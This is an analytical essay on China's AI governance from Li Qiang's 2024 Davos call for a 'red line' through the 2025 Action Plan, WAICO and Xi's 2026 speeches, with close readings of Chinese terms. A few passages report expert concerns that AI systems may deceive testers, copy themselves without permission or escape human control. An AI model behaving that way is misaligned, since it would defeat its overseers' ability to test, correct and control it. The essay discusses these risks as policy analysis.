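# Li Qiang's 2024 call for an AI "red line" and China's AI governance since

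## What Li Qiang said at Davos in January 2024

On 16 January 2024 Li Qiang, the premier of China, told the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of government and business leaders in Davos that the development of artificial intelligence needs "a red line that must not be crossed". The English wording comes from AFP's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024). In AI policy, a red line is a limit that AI systems or their developers must never cross, whatever the benefit. Li did not say what that limit should be. But his remark is a useful benchmark for judging what China has since done about the risks of AI, because it was short and public and came from near the top of the Chinese state.

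As premier, Li heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and ranks second in the leadership after Xi Jinping. He was the most senior Chinese official to come to Davos since Xi in 2017, according to The Irish Times' *World entering new period of turbulence and transformation, China's premier tells Davos* (2024). Li was the Communist Party's chief in Shanghai from 2017 to 2022, so he was running the city when it launched the World AI Conference (WAIC) in 2018. China now announces much of its international AI policy at that conference. But Li came to Davos mainly to talk about the economy, when foreign investors' confidence in it had fallen to a historic low, according to Axios' *Chinese premier Li Qiang seeks to reassure global investors at Davos* (2024).

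Li's warning about AI risk in January 2024 was consistent with his government's existing position. Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering on China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) warned of "unpredictable risks" and asked all countries to give development and security equal emphasis. Within a week, China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for the initiative to be circulated as a General Assembly document (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). In November, China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement from a summit in Britain on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). King & Wood Mallesons' *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), a law firm's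 survey of AI law, counts 28 countries and the European Union as signatories.

### A reply to a question

The published text of Li's speech, *Davos 2024* (Li, 2024), mentions artificial intelligence once, between big data and blockchain in a list of technologies that China is putting to use faster. The sentence belongs to a passage about China's capacity for innovation, and its point is that the country is a good place to invest. The Forum's press release on the speech, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang Lays Out Proposals for Rebuilding Global Trust* (World Economic Forum, 2024), does not mention AI. The usual account, which AFP gave on the day, mistakenly places the red line in the speech. *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024), a page of leaders' quotations on the Forum's website, makes a similar mistake by attributing Li's other remarks on AI to his "special address".

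Li made the "red line" remark after his address. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), he took questions from Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, on AI governance and the multilateral system once the address was over. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, summarised the answer at more length than the news agencies did, describing a lengthy reply to a question about "what role will China play" in the global governance of AI. The World Economic Forum's recording, *Achieving Security and Cooperation in a Fractured World*, runs to almost 43 minutes and lists both men as speakers under the title of a special address, which may be why reports merged the speech and the conversation.

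Li's reply lacks the official standing of his address, which the Chinese government published in two languages and stands behind in full. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' own account of the day summarised his answer on AI as saying that AI should put people first, benefit everyone, do good under good governance and serve the progress of civilisation. It mentioned neither the red line nor human control of machines. Xinhua's *In Davos, Chinese premier shares view on tackling global challenges* (2024), the state news agency's feature on the event, leaves out the whole exchange on AI. The ministry's omission may not mean much, since it covered Li's answer on multilateralism in the same sentence and had to drop something, but it dropped the only part of the AI answer that would have restricted anybody.

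The notes to a bilingual podcast, China Buzzwords' *Chinese Premier Li Qiang Talks Economy and AI at Davos 2024* (2024), include part of the reply in Chinese. In it, Li mentions two expert committees of the World AI Conference, one for strategic planning and one for ethics. He takes them as a sign that development and governance must go together, and ends with 既要用好它，更要管好它, roughly "we must use it well and, even more, manage it well". The podcast's English version, "but also to manage it well", loses the emphasis that 更 puts on management. The Chinese is probably Li's own wording, because the podcast's Chinese for another passage, about looking at the Alps from a distance, matches the published speech.

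### Four claims

From these accounts one can put together four claims, and each gives a test for what China did later.

Li said that human beings must control machines and not the other way round, according to *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) by Caixin, a Chinese business magazine that had its own staff in Davos. This was the part of his reply closest to AI safety researchers' worry about a system that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. Human control was already settled policy. Three months earlier, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

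According to Concordia's summary, Li called for a red line that everyone must observe and nobody may ever cross. Such a limit would bind Chinese developers as much as American ones. His reason for wanting it is not clear-cut. In the words AFP quoted, he said that AI must move in a direction that helps humanity progress, then added, "So there should be a red line". He presented the limit as a way to keep AI useful to society. A line with that purpose could rule out AI-designed weapons and, on a broad reading, AI that enriches a few. Whiting reports that he also called AI "a double-edged sword" that brings opportunities but "poses risks to security and ethics".

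Li also said that the benefits of AI must reach most of humanity. He contrasted "the overwhelming majority of mankind" with "a small group of people", in AFP's wording, and Concordia adds that he wanted to prioritize the interests of developing countries. This part of his answer fitted best with his speech, whose final proposal was more cooperation between rich and poor countries and among poor ones.

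Li's last claim is that countries must work together on AI without "camp-based division or confrontation", a clear reference to the United States, which had recently tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Earlier in the speech he had objected to the use of science and technology to "restrict or contain" other countries. Thomet and Akkoc (2024), in *In Davos, Chinese premier takes aim at trade 'barriers'*, reported that at a separate discussion in Davos the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, insisted that the controls were "not a technology blockade" and served only to keep American technology out of the hands of strategic rivals. Here too Li was repeating the 2023 Initiative, in which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

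Human control and the red line concern danger, while shared benefits and cooperation without blocs concern access, in which China has an obvious stake as long as American export controls stand. Widening access and limiting danger can conflict, because as capable AI spreads, more developers have to respect the limit. They can also support each other, because a limit that "all" must observe requires agreement between the United States and China, which is hard to imagine between closed camps. Li did not discuss this tension, but it is the main reason to keep the four claims separate, since a government can press hard for access in the name of AI governance and do very little about the red line.

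### What he left out

Li did not say which capability or use lies beyond the red line, who decides that someone has crossed it, or what happens then. A workable limit would be more specific. It would, for example, prohibit companies from releasing a model that gives real help in making a biological weapon, name a body to test for this before release, and take away the licence of any company that releases such a model anyway. Each part of that rule is open to dispute, which is why a general call for a red line is much easier to make.

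Li had possible red lines to choose from. In December 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had published a white paper on digital governance, which Concordia described in the same issue of AI Safety in China. The paper discussed the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, dangers to critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and the loss of control over AI, though much of this drew on foreign sources. It also recommended talks at the United Nations on restraining military uses. Six days before Li spoke, Zhejiang province, home to Alibaba, published an AI policy that proposed to look into a "negative list" for AI, which would name what is off limits or needs special permission. A local government was therefore at least considering something more definite than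 what the premier asked for.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further than Li at the same meeting. Whiting records that he spoke of an "existential threat" from runaway AI development and asked governments to work with companies on risk management frameworks and on monitoring future harms. His proposal was still vague, but he named a procedure and who should carry it out.

Concordia wrote at the time in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that Li "did not reveal any new policies", and the two committees he held up as examples dated from 2019 and 2022 at the latest. Concordia traced his references to Shanghai to his years as the city's leader and thought he might be hinting at a personal interest in its AI projects, though it called this unclear. It seems right that Li announced no new policies. Human control, wider access and opposition to blocs all had direct counterparts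 in the 2023 Initiative. The red line had no obvious counterpart there, but it was not a policy, because no one could have complied with it or broken it. Since a conference reply is a poor place to set out a regulation, it is fairer to judge Li's government by whether it supplied the details later, in texts such as the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and in its own domestic rules.

### The Chinese words

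Five Chinese terms in those later texts need careful reading, because the usual English translations blur some distinctions and add others that aren't in the Chinese.

"Red line" is *hongxian* (红线). Chinese officials often use *dixian* (底线) alongside it or in its place. Translators render *dixian* as "bottom line", but here it means the minimum level of safety to be kept, not the final figure in a set of accounts. King & Wood Mallesons use it this way when they warn that applying AI "without a bottom line" (没有底线) would bring a devastating crisis on human society. The two terms overlap, and a speaker may swap them for variety. But a red line forbids something in particular, while an official can promise to hold the bottom line on safety without naming a forbidden act. When a later text uses *dixian* where Li used "red line", it is worth checking whether the text forbids anything specific.

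*Anquan* (安全) is the ordinary Chinese word for both "safety" and "security", and in AI policy it covers accidents, misuse, cybersecurity and political stability. The "risks to security and ethics" in the English version of Li's reply could therefore be risks of almost any kind. Concordia often writes "safety/security" to keep both meanings. The word alone doesn't show whether a Chinese rule on AI *anquan* requires, for example, filters for political content or tests of whether a model helps with weapons.

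"Loss of control" is *shikong* (失控). Strictly, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but Chinese speakers also use it more loosely for technology getting out of hand. Its opposite, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), is equally flexible. Rebecca Arcesati, in *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the Stanford website DigiChina, writes that control in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Li's demand at Davos mostly avoids this ambiguity because he specified that humans should control machines. His June 2026 warning of "risks of losing control of technology", quoted in The Star's *Li* (2026), was less specific. He could have meant an AI system that no one can control, or innovation that moves faster than regulation.

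## The 2025 Action Plan and the organisation that followed

Li had a better occasion than Davos to explain where the red line lay when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, less than six months later. No official of his rank had attended the conference before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of his speech, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), does not mention a red line or explicitly demand human control. Li acknowledged new challenges in law, security, employment and ethics. He suggested that countries innovate together, help poorer countries catch up, and coordinate their rules so that AI stays "safe, reliable, and controllable". "Controllable" is presumably a translation of *kekong*, which can be read loosely, so it does little to clarify where the red line lay.

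The conference also issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). One of its five parts deals with safety, and much of that part concerns data protection, hacking, disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. The declaration does not mention red lines. It refers to human control only indirectly, in a sentence about using AI to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University described the declaration as a way to extend and implement China's 2023 Initiative in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024). But the declaration was weaker on human control than the Initiative, which had called for AI to always remain under human control.

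### What the Action Plan is mostly about

The July 2025 conference produced a longer and more practical text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published on 26 July. Most of its 13 points are about building and using AI. Points 1 and 3 call for wider adoption in factories, hospitals, schools and farms, and point 9 calls for public services to lead in adopting it. Point 4 covers power supply, networks and data centres, especially in developing countries, and point 7 covers AI's use of energy and water.

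Point 5 promotes open source, meaning software and models that anyone may reuse, and point 6 promotes the supply and exchange of data. Point 8 supports common technical standards through existing international bodies. The last three points cover the United Nations as the main channel for governance, help for developing countries in building their own AI capacity, and regular contact among companies, researchers and officials.

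Point 2, on innovation, reflects the plan's overall emphasis on promoting AI development. It encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and asks governments to create friendly policies and remove technology barriers. The plan does not ask developers to slow down.

The foreign ministry published the plan, so it is fair to treat it as state policy. But Concordia AI pointed out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

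### The safety measures

Point 10 deals only with safety. It begins with risk assessment, which means working out early what could go wrong with AI and preparing specific measures against it. The aim is a safety framework that many countries would recognise.

"Categorized and tiered management" means sorting AI systems by type and level of risk, so that a program that helps run a power station, for example, would face stricter rules than one that recommends films. Regulators would need testing and evaluation to find out what a model can do before they could assign it to a tier.

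The plan also calls for information sharing and emergency response. The official English version has "the sharing of information", but the Chinese is more specific. It has 威胁信息共享, the sharing of *threat* information, which is cybersecurity specialists' term for warning one another about attacks. For example, a laboratory that discovered a way to make chatbots explain how to produce a nerve agent would alert laboratories in other countries. Emergency response concerns what happens after something has gone wrong, including who may order a company to take a dangerous model offline, which the plan leaves open.

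Two of the remaining measures, interpretability and traceability, are more technical. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output, which would let people check more than a system's answers. The plan asks for more research spending on interpretability, transparency and safer development methods. Traceability means keeping records that let an investigator link a harmful output to the service, and perhaps the user, behind it. Its stated purpose is to prevent misuse and abuse, so it mainly addresses people who do harm with AI, not systems that escape human direction. Point 10 also covers the security of training data and asks for open platforms on which countries can share good practice.

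Someone who feared a loss of control over AI would want most of the measures on this list, but the plan sets no dates and does not specify which test results should stop a release. A company could run every proposed test, find that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, and still release the model without violating the plan.

Other points contain smaller safety clauses. Point 8 includes security and ethics among the areas that need technical standards and calls for a balance between progress and risk prevention. Under point 9, governments should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in public services. Point 12 proposes platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments, so that a model tested in one country would not need retesting in another. That could matter a good deal for countries without their own testing laboratories, though they would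 have to trust whoever did the testing. Concordia AI also counts the guidelines for open-source communities in point 5 as a safety measure. A developer cannot recall a powerful model once people have downloaded it, so wider access directly creates a safety problem.

### Li's four claims in the plan

The plan gives much more attention to some of Li's Davos claims than to others. Shared benefits are a theme in nearly all of it, and it reflects the idea of cooperation without blocs by calling for fewer technology barriers and a central role for the UN. It acknowledges "unprecedented risks and challenges" and names controllability as a goal, but the English text contains neither "red line" nor "loss of control".

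The gap also appears in the Chinese text on the news site Huanqiu, so translation does not explain it. That text does not contain *hongxian*, *shikong* or the vaguer *dixian* ("bottom line"). It uses *kekong* twice, once in a list of qualities that AI should have and once in the list of principles. Li had made plain at Davos that humans must do the controlling, but neither passage specifies this.

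Li made the point again when he opened the conference on the day the plan came out, saying that technology must remain a tool that humans harness and control, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). His speech was therefore firmer about human control than the plan his government presented there.

His examples of risk were milder than that principle might suggest. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that he mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and "AI proliferation". The first two are everyday problems. The third is an odd concern in a speech that offered Chinese AI products to other countries, unless he meant the spread of AI to people who would misuse it. China Daily did not explain the term. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI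 regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reported that Li also said society urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. President Trump had announced cuts to AI regulation in the United States days earlier.

Li's sharper language was about access. He warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few states and firms, and complained of a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent, according to Reuters (2025). None of these reports mentions a red line, but he may still have mentioned one, because the government never published his full remarks, as Concordia AI noted. Its staff, who were in the hall, thought his main messages were very similar to those of 2024.

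### The scientists' red lines

Scientists did call for red lines in Shanghai that week. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, held its fourth session there from 22 to 25 July. The Shanghai Consensus, a statement issued at the end of the session, warned that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Concordia's chief executive.

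The signatories asked developers to provide assurance that their most advanced systems are safe, and called for research into systems that are safe by design. They also wanted global commitments to behavioural, verifiable red lines. These would limit what a system does, such as copying itself to another computer without permission, and outsiders could check whether anyone had crossed them. Li had not specified either property at Davos.

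But the Consensus states its signatories' own views, not Chinese policy. Two of them, Hinton and Yao, did meet Chen Jining before the conference. Chen is Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Official accounts of Hinton's meetings don't record which risks came up. The plan appeared a day after the dialogue ended, too soon to reflect its statement, but earlier sessions had produced similar statements, so the plan's drafters could have taken up the idea. The scientists have continued to meet, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records a fifth session, which again dealt with a possible loss of control.

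### A new organisation

Li's main announcement in July 2025 was a proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. State media said its goals were to deepen cooperation on innovation, close the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance. Li had made almost exactly the same suggestions in 2024. At a ministerial meeting during the conference, the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, invited other countries to help design the body. Concordia AI observed that the official account of that meeting emphasised closing the AI divide rather than risk.

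The government kept to that explanation. In June 2026 the State Council's information office held a press conference on the organisation, and CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, described the proposal as a response to the call of the "Global South", a common name for developing countries.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. According to Caixin Global (2026), the organisation is outside the UN system, and its founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Venezuela. No major Western democracy joined. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

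Safety is a small part of WAICO's stated purposes. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a regional communications body that includes six of the founding members, gives a fuller list in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). One of the three objectives it lists is to promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI; the others are cooperation and access. The main functions on the list are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. The standards could cover safety tests, but nothing on the list requires them to.

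### The 2026 Chair's Statement

The conference that opened the day after the signing gave far more space to safety than the Action Plan had. Four of the 15 points in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) deal with it, compared with one of the plan's 13. Point 7 repeats several of the plan's measures, such as tiered management and emergency response, but adds that AI must always remain "under human control", bringing back a phrase from the 2023 Initiative.

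Point 8 covers the threat frontier AI poses to banks, power grids, telecommunications and transport. It calls on the world's leading AI companies to pursue research "with prudence", put guardrails on their models and release them safely, whereas the plan a year earlier had encouraged boldness. Point 9 calls for clear limits on what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may decide and do, with records of their behaviour and warnings when something looks wrong. Point 10 calls on countries to work together against terrorists and criminal groups that use AI, and to set up ways of managing a crisis worldwide.

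The statement also calls on everyone to "secure the bottom line of security", but it contains almost no specific prohibitions. The boundaries for agents come closest to a red line, but the statement leaves others to define them.

The chair's statement also carries less authority than its length suggests. Such a statement is the host's own account of a meeting, and other governments do not have to sign it. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) appeared on 17 July, the first of the conference's four days, so China must have written it before most of the discussions took place. It is good evidence of what the Chinese government wanted to say publicly, but not of what anyone else had agreed to.

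### Influence, or one policy?

Many outside analysts see the programme mainly as a bid for influence and customers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same DigiChina collection as Arcesati, calls WAICO a way to compete with the United States over global governance and a "pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its chips, models and software. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in this one. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in ASPI's *AI Under Heaven* that China can set the agenda because most members have little AI of their own. He describes a cooperation centre in Malaysia as a showcase for Chinese products and standards. In July 2026, China promised to build more such centres with regional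 groups.

Chinese scholars close to the programme answer that access and safety belong together. *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026), published by Xinhua, argues that developing countries need the ability to choose, apply and govern AI for themselves, not just finished products. On this view, training and computing power are also safety measures, because a government without engineers cannot test a foreign model or tell when it has gone wrong. UN Secretary-General Guterres also paired the two aims in his speech in Shanghai, where, according to the United Nations, he asked for affordable computing power and open models, and for common approaches to testing and risk assessment.

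Some Western campaigners on AI risk are hopeful as well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, quotes Li's 2025 speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In the quoted sentence, Li asks for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". That shows a wish to coordinate, but such a framework could cover almost anything, and Li spent much of the speech on access to AI.

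*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both interpretations of WAICO. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part and attended the conference, thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intent but the other is right about the substance, because the training and computing power on offer closely match what the UN wants to fund. He also reports that people close to Chinese regulators still take "safety" to mean mainly the security and control of information. If so, spreading Chinese safety standards might do more to spread censorship than to prevent a loss of control over AI.

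The two interpretations are compatible, and self-interest doesn't make a safety measure useless. But the way the work has been divided counts against the idea of a single policy. Wang and Jiang, two researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, describe the year after the Action Plan as a move from principles to mechanisms, capacity building and projects. The work on access produced an organisation with a headquarters and a Chinese pledge of 5,000 training places, whereas safety was addressed in four points of a statement that no other government had to sign. A laboratory where WAICO's members could test models before adopting them would be the obvious way to join the two, and the plan's proposal for mutual recognition of safety assessments was a start on that. But such a laboratory is not among the agreement's purposes, as China has described them, or the functions listed by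 the RCC.

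## How Chinese leaders' warnings changed from 2025 to 2026

Between January 2025 and July 2026, China's top leaders began to warn openly about losing control of technology, at first in general terms and then about AI in particular. They did not repeat the phrase Li had used at Davos, "red line" (*hongxian*). It does not appear in three speeches that Xi gave in 2026 or in one that Li gave, all of which are publicly available in full in Chinese.

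### Two warnings in 2025

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, represented China at Davos a year after Li. Like Li, he discussed AI's dangers when answering a question after his speech. According to the website Geopolitechs, he said on 21 January 2025 that "uncontrolled competition among nations" would make "gray rhino" risks (large, obvious dangers that people ignore) imminent. MIRI's July 2026 memo, which collects encouraging quotations from Chinese officials, gives the phrase as "reckless competition".

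Ding was more worried about rivalry between states than about AI itself, and he did not say what harm the rhino would do. He wanted the United Nations to lead in writing rules for AI, as it had in managing nuclear and biological dangers. He also compared regulation to a car's brakes, saying that nobody dares to accelerate on a highway without them. This was an argument for developing AI quickly and safely, and Ding said the main purpose of China's AI was to transform the economy and improve its people's lives. MIRI's memo omits this part of his answer.

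Xi addressed the Politburo on 25 April 2025, at its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an outside expert lectures, Xi speaks, and state media publish a summary. Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He asked for faster work on laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated the Chinese phrase for these systems, 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 (Guizhou Daily, 2025), almost word for word in January and July 2026.

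Most of the April summary concerns self-reliance and how to "win superiority" in AI. It also uses *kekong* ("controllable") in two senses. Xi wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and he wanted chips and basic software to be 自主可控, "autonomously controllable", which means no foreign supplier can cut China off.

### A phrase that took four months to appear

On 30 January 2026 Xi spoke to the Politburo about the industries of the future, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots. The only warning in Xinhua's summary, published the next day and translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, is a bland instruction to "guard against related risks".

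Xi's full speech was more specific. It was published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, in an issue that CGTN (2026) announced for 1 June. Xi asked officials to prepare for "new types of risk" such as technology out of control, breakdowns of ethics and the misuse of data (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用). He was speaking about future industries in general, so "technology" could as easily mean gene editing as AI.

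Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave the lecture that day. His think tank had discussed the loss of control over AI in a 2023 white paper. He may have raised the subject, but the summary does not include what he told the Politburo.

Because of the delay, outsiders comparing the two Politburo summaries would have concluded that Xi had become less concerned about risk between April 2025 and January 2026. Summaries of closed meetings are therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese leader did not say.

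### Li in Dalian

Li used the first two of Xi's phrases before an international audience on 24 June 2026, when he opened the "Summer Davos", the World Economic Forum's meeting in Dalian, China. According to the Chinese text of his speech, he said that technology was advancing at an unprecedented speed and that its 不可控性, "uncontrollability", had risen markedly. AI had made innovation far more efficient, he said, but the risks of 技术失控 (loss of control over technology) and 伦理失范 (breakdown of ethical norms) had become more prominent. He warned that serious consequences were very likely if governance failed to keep up.

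The English versions are milder, using "could" where Li said 很可能 ("very likely"). Xinhua's short report, *China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026), translates the two risks as "technological runaway and ethical lapses", says the consequences "could be severe", and leaves out the sentence about uncontrollability. Hürriyet Daily News' *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos* refers to "losing control of technology" and says "there could be serious consequences".

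Li named AI at the start of the sentence, then mentioned breakthroughs in all kinds of frontier fields before the risks, so even the full Chinese text does not tie the risks to AI alone. He gave no example of a severe consequence.

*Qiushi* had printed the same eight characters three weeks earlier, so Li was almost certainly repeating an agreed line. This makes the warning stronger evidence of what the leadership as a whole was willing to say, though weaker evidence of Li's personal alarm. The warning also had an official standing that the red line lacked, because it came in a prepared address that the state news agency published in full.

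### Xi's two speeches in July

On 8 July Xi told a gathering of about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing that AI and other frontier technologies were developing ever faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "becoming increasingly apparent". The translation is from *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily. Xinhua's official English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits the sword image. Li had used the same image at Davos.

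The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that Xi's tone had escalated from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That slightly overstates the change, since the image of a double-edged sword also implies benefits, but Xi did describe the danger as already visible. He asked for ethical standards for AI and the life sciences and for better protection of critical facilities. This was the last of his six points, after research capacity, industry, young scientists, funding and the evaluation of research.

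Nine days later, on 17 July, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai before foreign leaders including the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. Risk was now the second of four points. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "strengthen the line of security", prevent misuse, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". His 2023 Initiative had already called for human control. The new demand came in his closing remarks, when he said that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", "we must ... constantly refine measures to forestall ...".

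The Chinese text links AI's progress to safety work more closely than the English does, through the construction 越……越 ("the more ... the more"): the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against *shikong*. Safety work therefore has to speed up when the technology does, whereas the English "constantly refine" would allow steady work at any pace. The same Chinese sentence also includes a call for more precision in judging how far regulation should go, which is a caution against too much regulation as well as too little.

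Other differences between the two versions affect how strict Xi appears to be:

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 筑牢安全底线 | make the safety (or security) bottom line firm | "strengthen the line of security" |
| 安全如何保障？ | how is safety (or security) to be guaranteed? | "How to ensure security" |
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | give development and safety (or security) equal weight | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |

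The Chinese word translated as "line" in "line of security" is *dixian*, the minimum to be kept. An English reader could confuse it with Li's red line, but Xi did not specify an act that would breach it. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, translates *anquan* in the second example as "safety". The third example makes China seem more cautious in English than in Chinese, because the translators dropped the half of the sentence that gives development equal importance.

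The foreign ministry's summary for foreign readers, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the demand for human control but leaves out the sentence on loss of control. MIRI's memo quotes both, but puts the sentence on loss of control first and introduces it as a warning that "AI could escape human control". That goes slightly beyond what Xi said, since he asked for measures against a loss of control without describing how one might happen.

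### What Xi meant by loss of control

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, and finds it significant that he made it in public. She was one of five specialists who discussed the speech in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Outsiders had previously seen only summaries of Xi's fullest speeches on the subject. Other Chinese officials had already raised related concerns in public. Li had loosely linked AI with technology out of control three weeks before Xi's speech, and in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button", as MIRI's memo records.

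But Arcesati doubts that Xi shares AI safety researchers' main worry, which is alignment, or whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. A misaligned model might behave well in tests and then work against its users. Someone can fear a loss of control for different reasons, such as criminals stealing a model or an automated power grid failing.

The best clue she finds is Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). 内生 means arising from within, so inherent risks come from the technology itself, while secondary, or derived, risks come from its effects on the world. A model that deceives its testers would be an inherent risk, and mass unemployment caused by a model that works perfectly would be a secondary one. By naming inherent risks, Xi acknowledged that an AI system can be dangerous even when nobody means to misuse it, which is also the starting point for alignment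 researchers.

The phrase "inherent risks" is only limited evidence of concern about losing control of AI, because it also covers ordinary defects, such as a medical chatbot inventing a dose. Arcesati says only that the wording could reflect more worry about unpredictable behaviour. She also points to an essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, that seems to widen "human control" to include preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. A society could gradually lose that kind of control by leaving too many decisions to machines, even if they follow their instructions exactly.

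Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argues that Chinese leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks because Chinese models lagged and the dangers of the most advanced systems seemed remote. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she says, a country that wants to lead has to address the concerns of foreign governments and scientists. She mentions that more than 200 prominent people signed a 2025 appeal for binding AI red lines.

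The order of Xi's points only partly supports her explanation. Risk moved up to second in Shanghai, but it had come last in Beijing nine days earlier, so the foreign audience may explain the change. The early warning system she singles out was already in the April 2025 summary. Xi's wording supports her explanation better, since he moved from "related risks" in one public text to "loss of control" in another within six months. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

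Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China is more confident about the practical effect. She expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Her forecast does not depend on whether Xi has alignment in mind, because a government that feared only hackers or unrest would want such tests too. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference, describes the leaders' speeches as broad guidance for companies to interpret. People in the smaller sessions asked narrower questions, such as whether AI agents should bear legal liability and whether humanoid robots need identity numbers so that officials can monitor them.

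Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Xi was speaking to countries without leading AI companies of their own, and that his promise to respect their cultures may appeal to them even if Washington dismisses it. But she doubts that China would put such promises ahead of its political interests. For example, Taiwan is building a language model on local data to reduce its dependence on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

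### Growth, open source and "overstretching"

The warnings take up a few sentences in speeches that mainly promote AI. In Dalian, Li told investors that users around the world had downloaded China's open-source models more than 10 billion times, and that China led the world in daily use of AI. He dismissed talk of a second "China shock" to other economies and spoke instead of "China Opportunity 2.0". He raised the spread of barriers and "technology blockades" immediately after the risk of runaway technology, and called for more cooperation to address both.

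In Shanghai, Xi first spoke about seizing a "rare, historic opportunity", and he encouraged open source before he mentioned any risk. He compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Three years earlier, at the Security Council, Zhang had compared it to a "runaway wild horse".

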